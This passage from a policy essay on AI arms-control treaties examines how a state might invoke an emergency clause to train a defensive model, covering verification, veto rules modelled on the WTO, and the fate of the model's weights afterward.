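A might decide that the help isn't worth the disclosure. The hospitals' logs show which of A's systems are vulnerable, and in the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body passes all the information it receives to the United States and China unfiltered. A country that feared either of them would be giving a potential attacker a list of targets. The panel could avoid this by examining the evidence on A's premises and publishing only its decision, but the other parties would then have to trust its judgment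 without seeing its reasons.

Public evidence would sometimes be enough, as it was for the WTO panel on Russian transit restrictions. Everyone can see a cyberattack that closes hospitals, but outsiders can't see the weaknesses that explain why A needs a stronger model. The invented procedure also gives outsiders a lot of access to the training run. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that China cannot accept verification that exposes its model weights and training methods to third parties. If they are right, China could sign a treaty with such a clause but might never invoke the clause.

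The panel can decide by majority only if the parties give up their vetoes. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing any run above 10²² operations, so either country could block A's defence without giving a reason. Each could also block a challenge inspection of itself. If inspectors suspected that the United States was training a second model at a hidden site, they would need the consent of the whole Executive Council, including the United States, to inspect it. Once the council agreed, the host country would have 24 hours to open the site.

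Wilkinson and colleagues expect a serious crisis to speed up decisions and weaken vetoes, as the 2008 financial crisis did in bank regulation. That seems plausible when a crisis threatens every country. But an attack on one country might give its rival a reason to use its veto, especially if the rival was behind the attack.

The WTO has a better rule, under which members adopt a panel's ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. An AI treaty could also let panel members stay in office until the parties agree on replacements, to avoid the kind of block on appointments that disabled the WTO's appeals body.

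### Returning to compliance with a model that still exists

On day 90, inspectors can confirm that A is no longer training above the limit. But the model still exists, so the treaty has to specify what happens to it.

The parties could require A to delete the weights, seal them in a store that opens only with the consent of several countries, or share the model with everyone. Deletion is the simplest choice, but A would have to train the model again if the attackers returned. A sealed copy would be available in a new emergency but would be a target for thieves. Sharing would remove A's advantage, but it is a poor choice for a defensive model because recipients could also use it to attack.

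Whatever the parties choose, they can confirm only what happens to the copies they know about. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about as much computation to train as A's, has 671 billion parameters, which fill about 670 gigabytes at one byte each. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to run a model of that size, and Scher and colleagues would allow a cluster of 16 outside the monitored facilities. A stolen copy could therefore run on equipment that nobody inspects. A could also use the model's answers to train smaller models. Inspectors would review the training data of runs above 10²² operations and might notice, but smaller runs would need no approval.

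Interviews and whistleblowers offer the best chance of finding a hidden copy. They work less well here than against a secret data centre, because one person could copy the weights, while a data centre needs many workers. The treaty could raise that person's risk of being caught by requiring A to keep a list of everyone who had access to the model and to make them available for interviews. It could also lower A's compute limit for a few years, to offset what A's researchers learned from the larger run.

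This would make A's return to compliance take much longer than the escape itself. A state that only suspended the limit would need lighter duties than those Scher and colleagues impose on a state that leaves for good. Otherwise, it would have no reason to use the escape clause instead of openly breaching the agreement. Even with lighter duties, A might still be answering inspectors' questions years after it had repaired the hospitals' computers.
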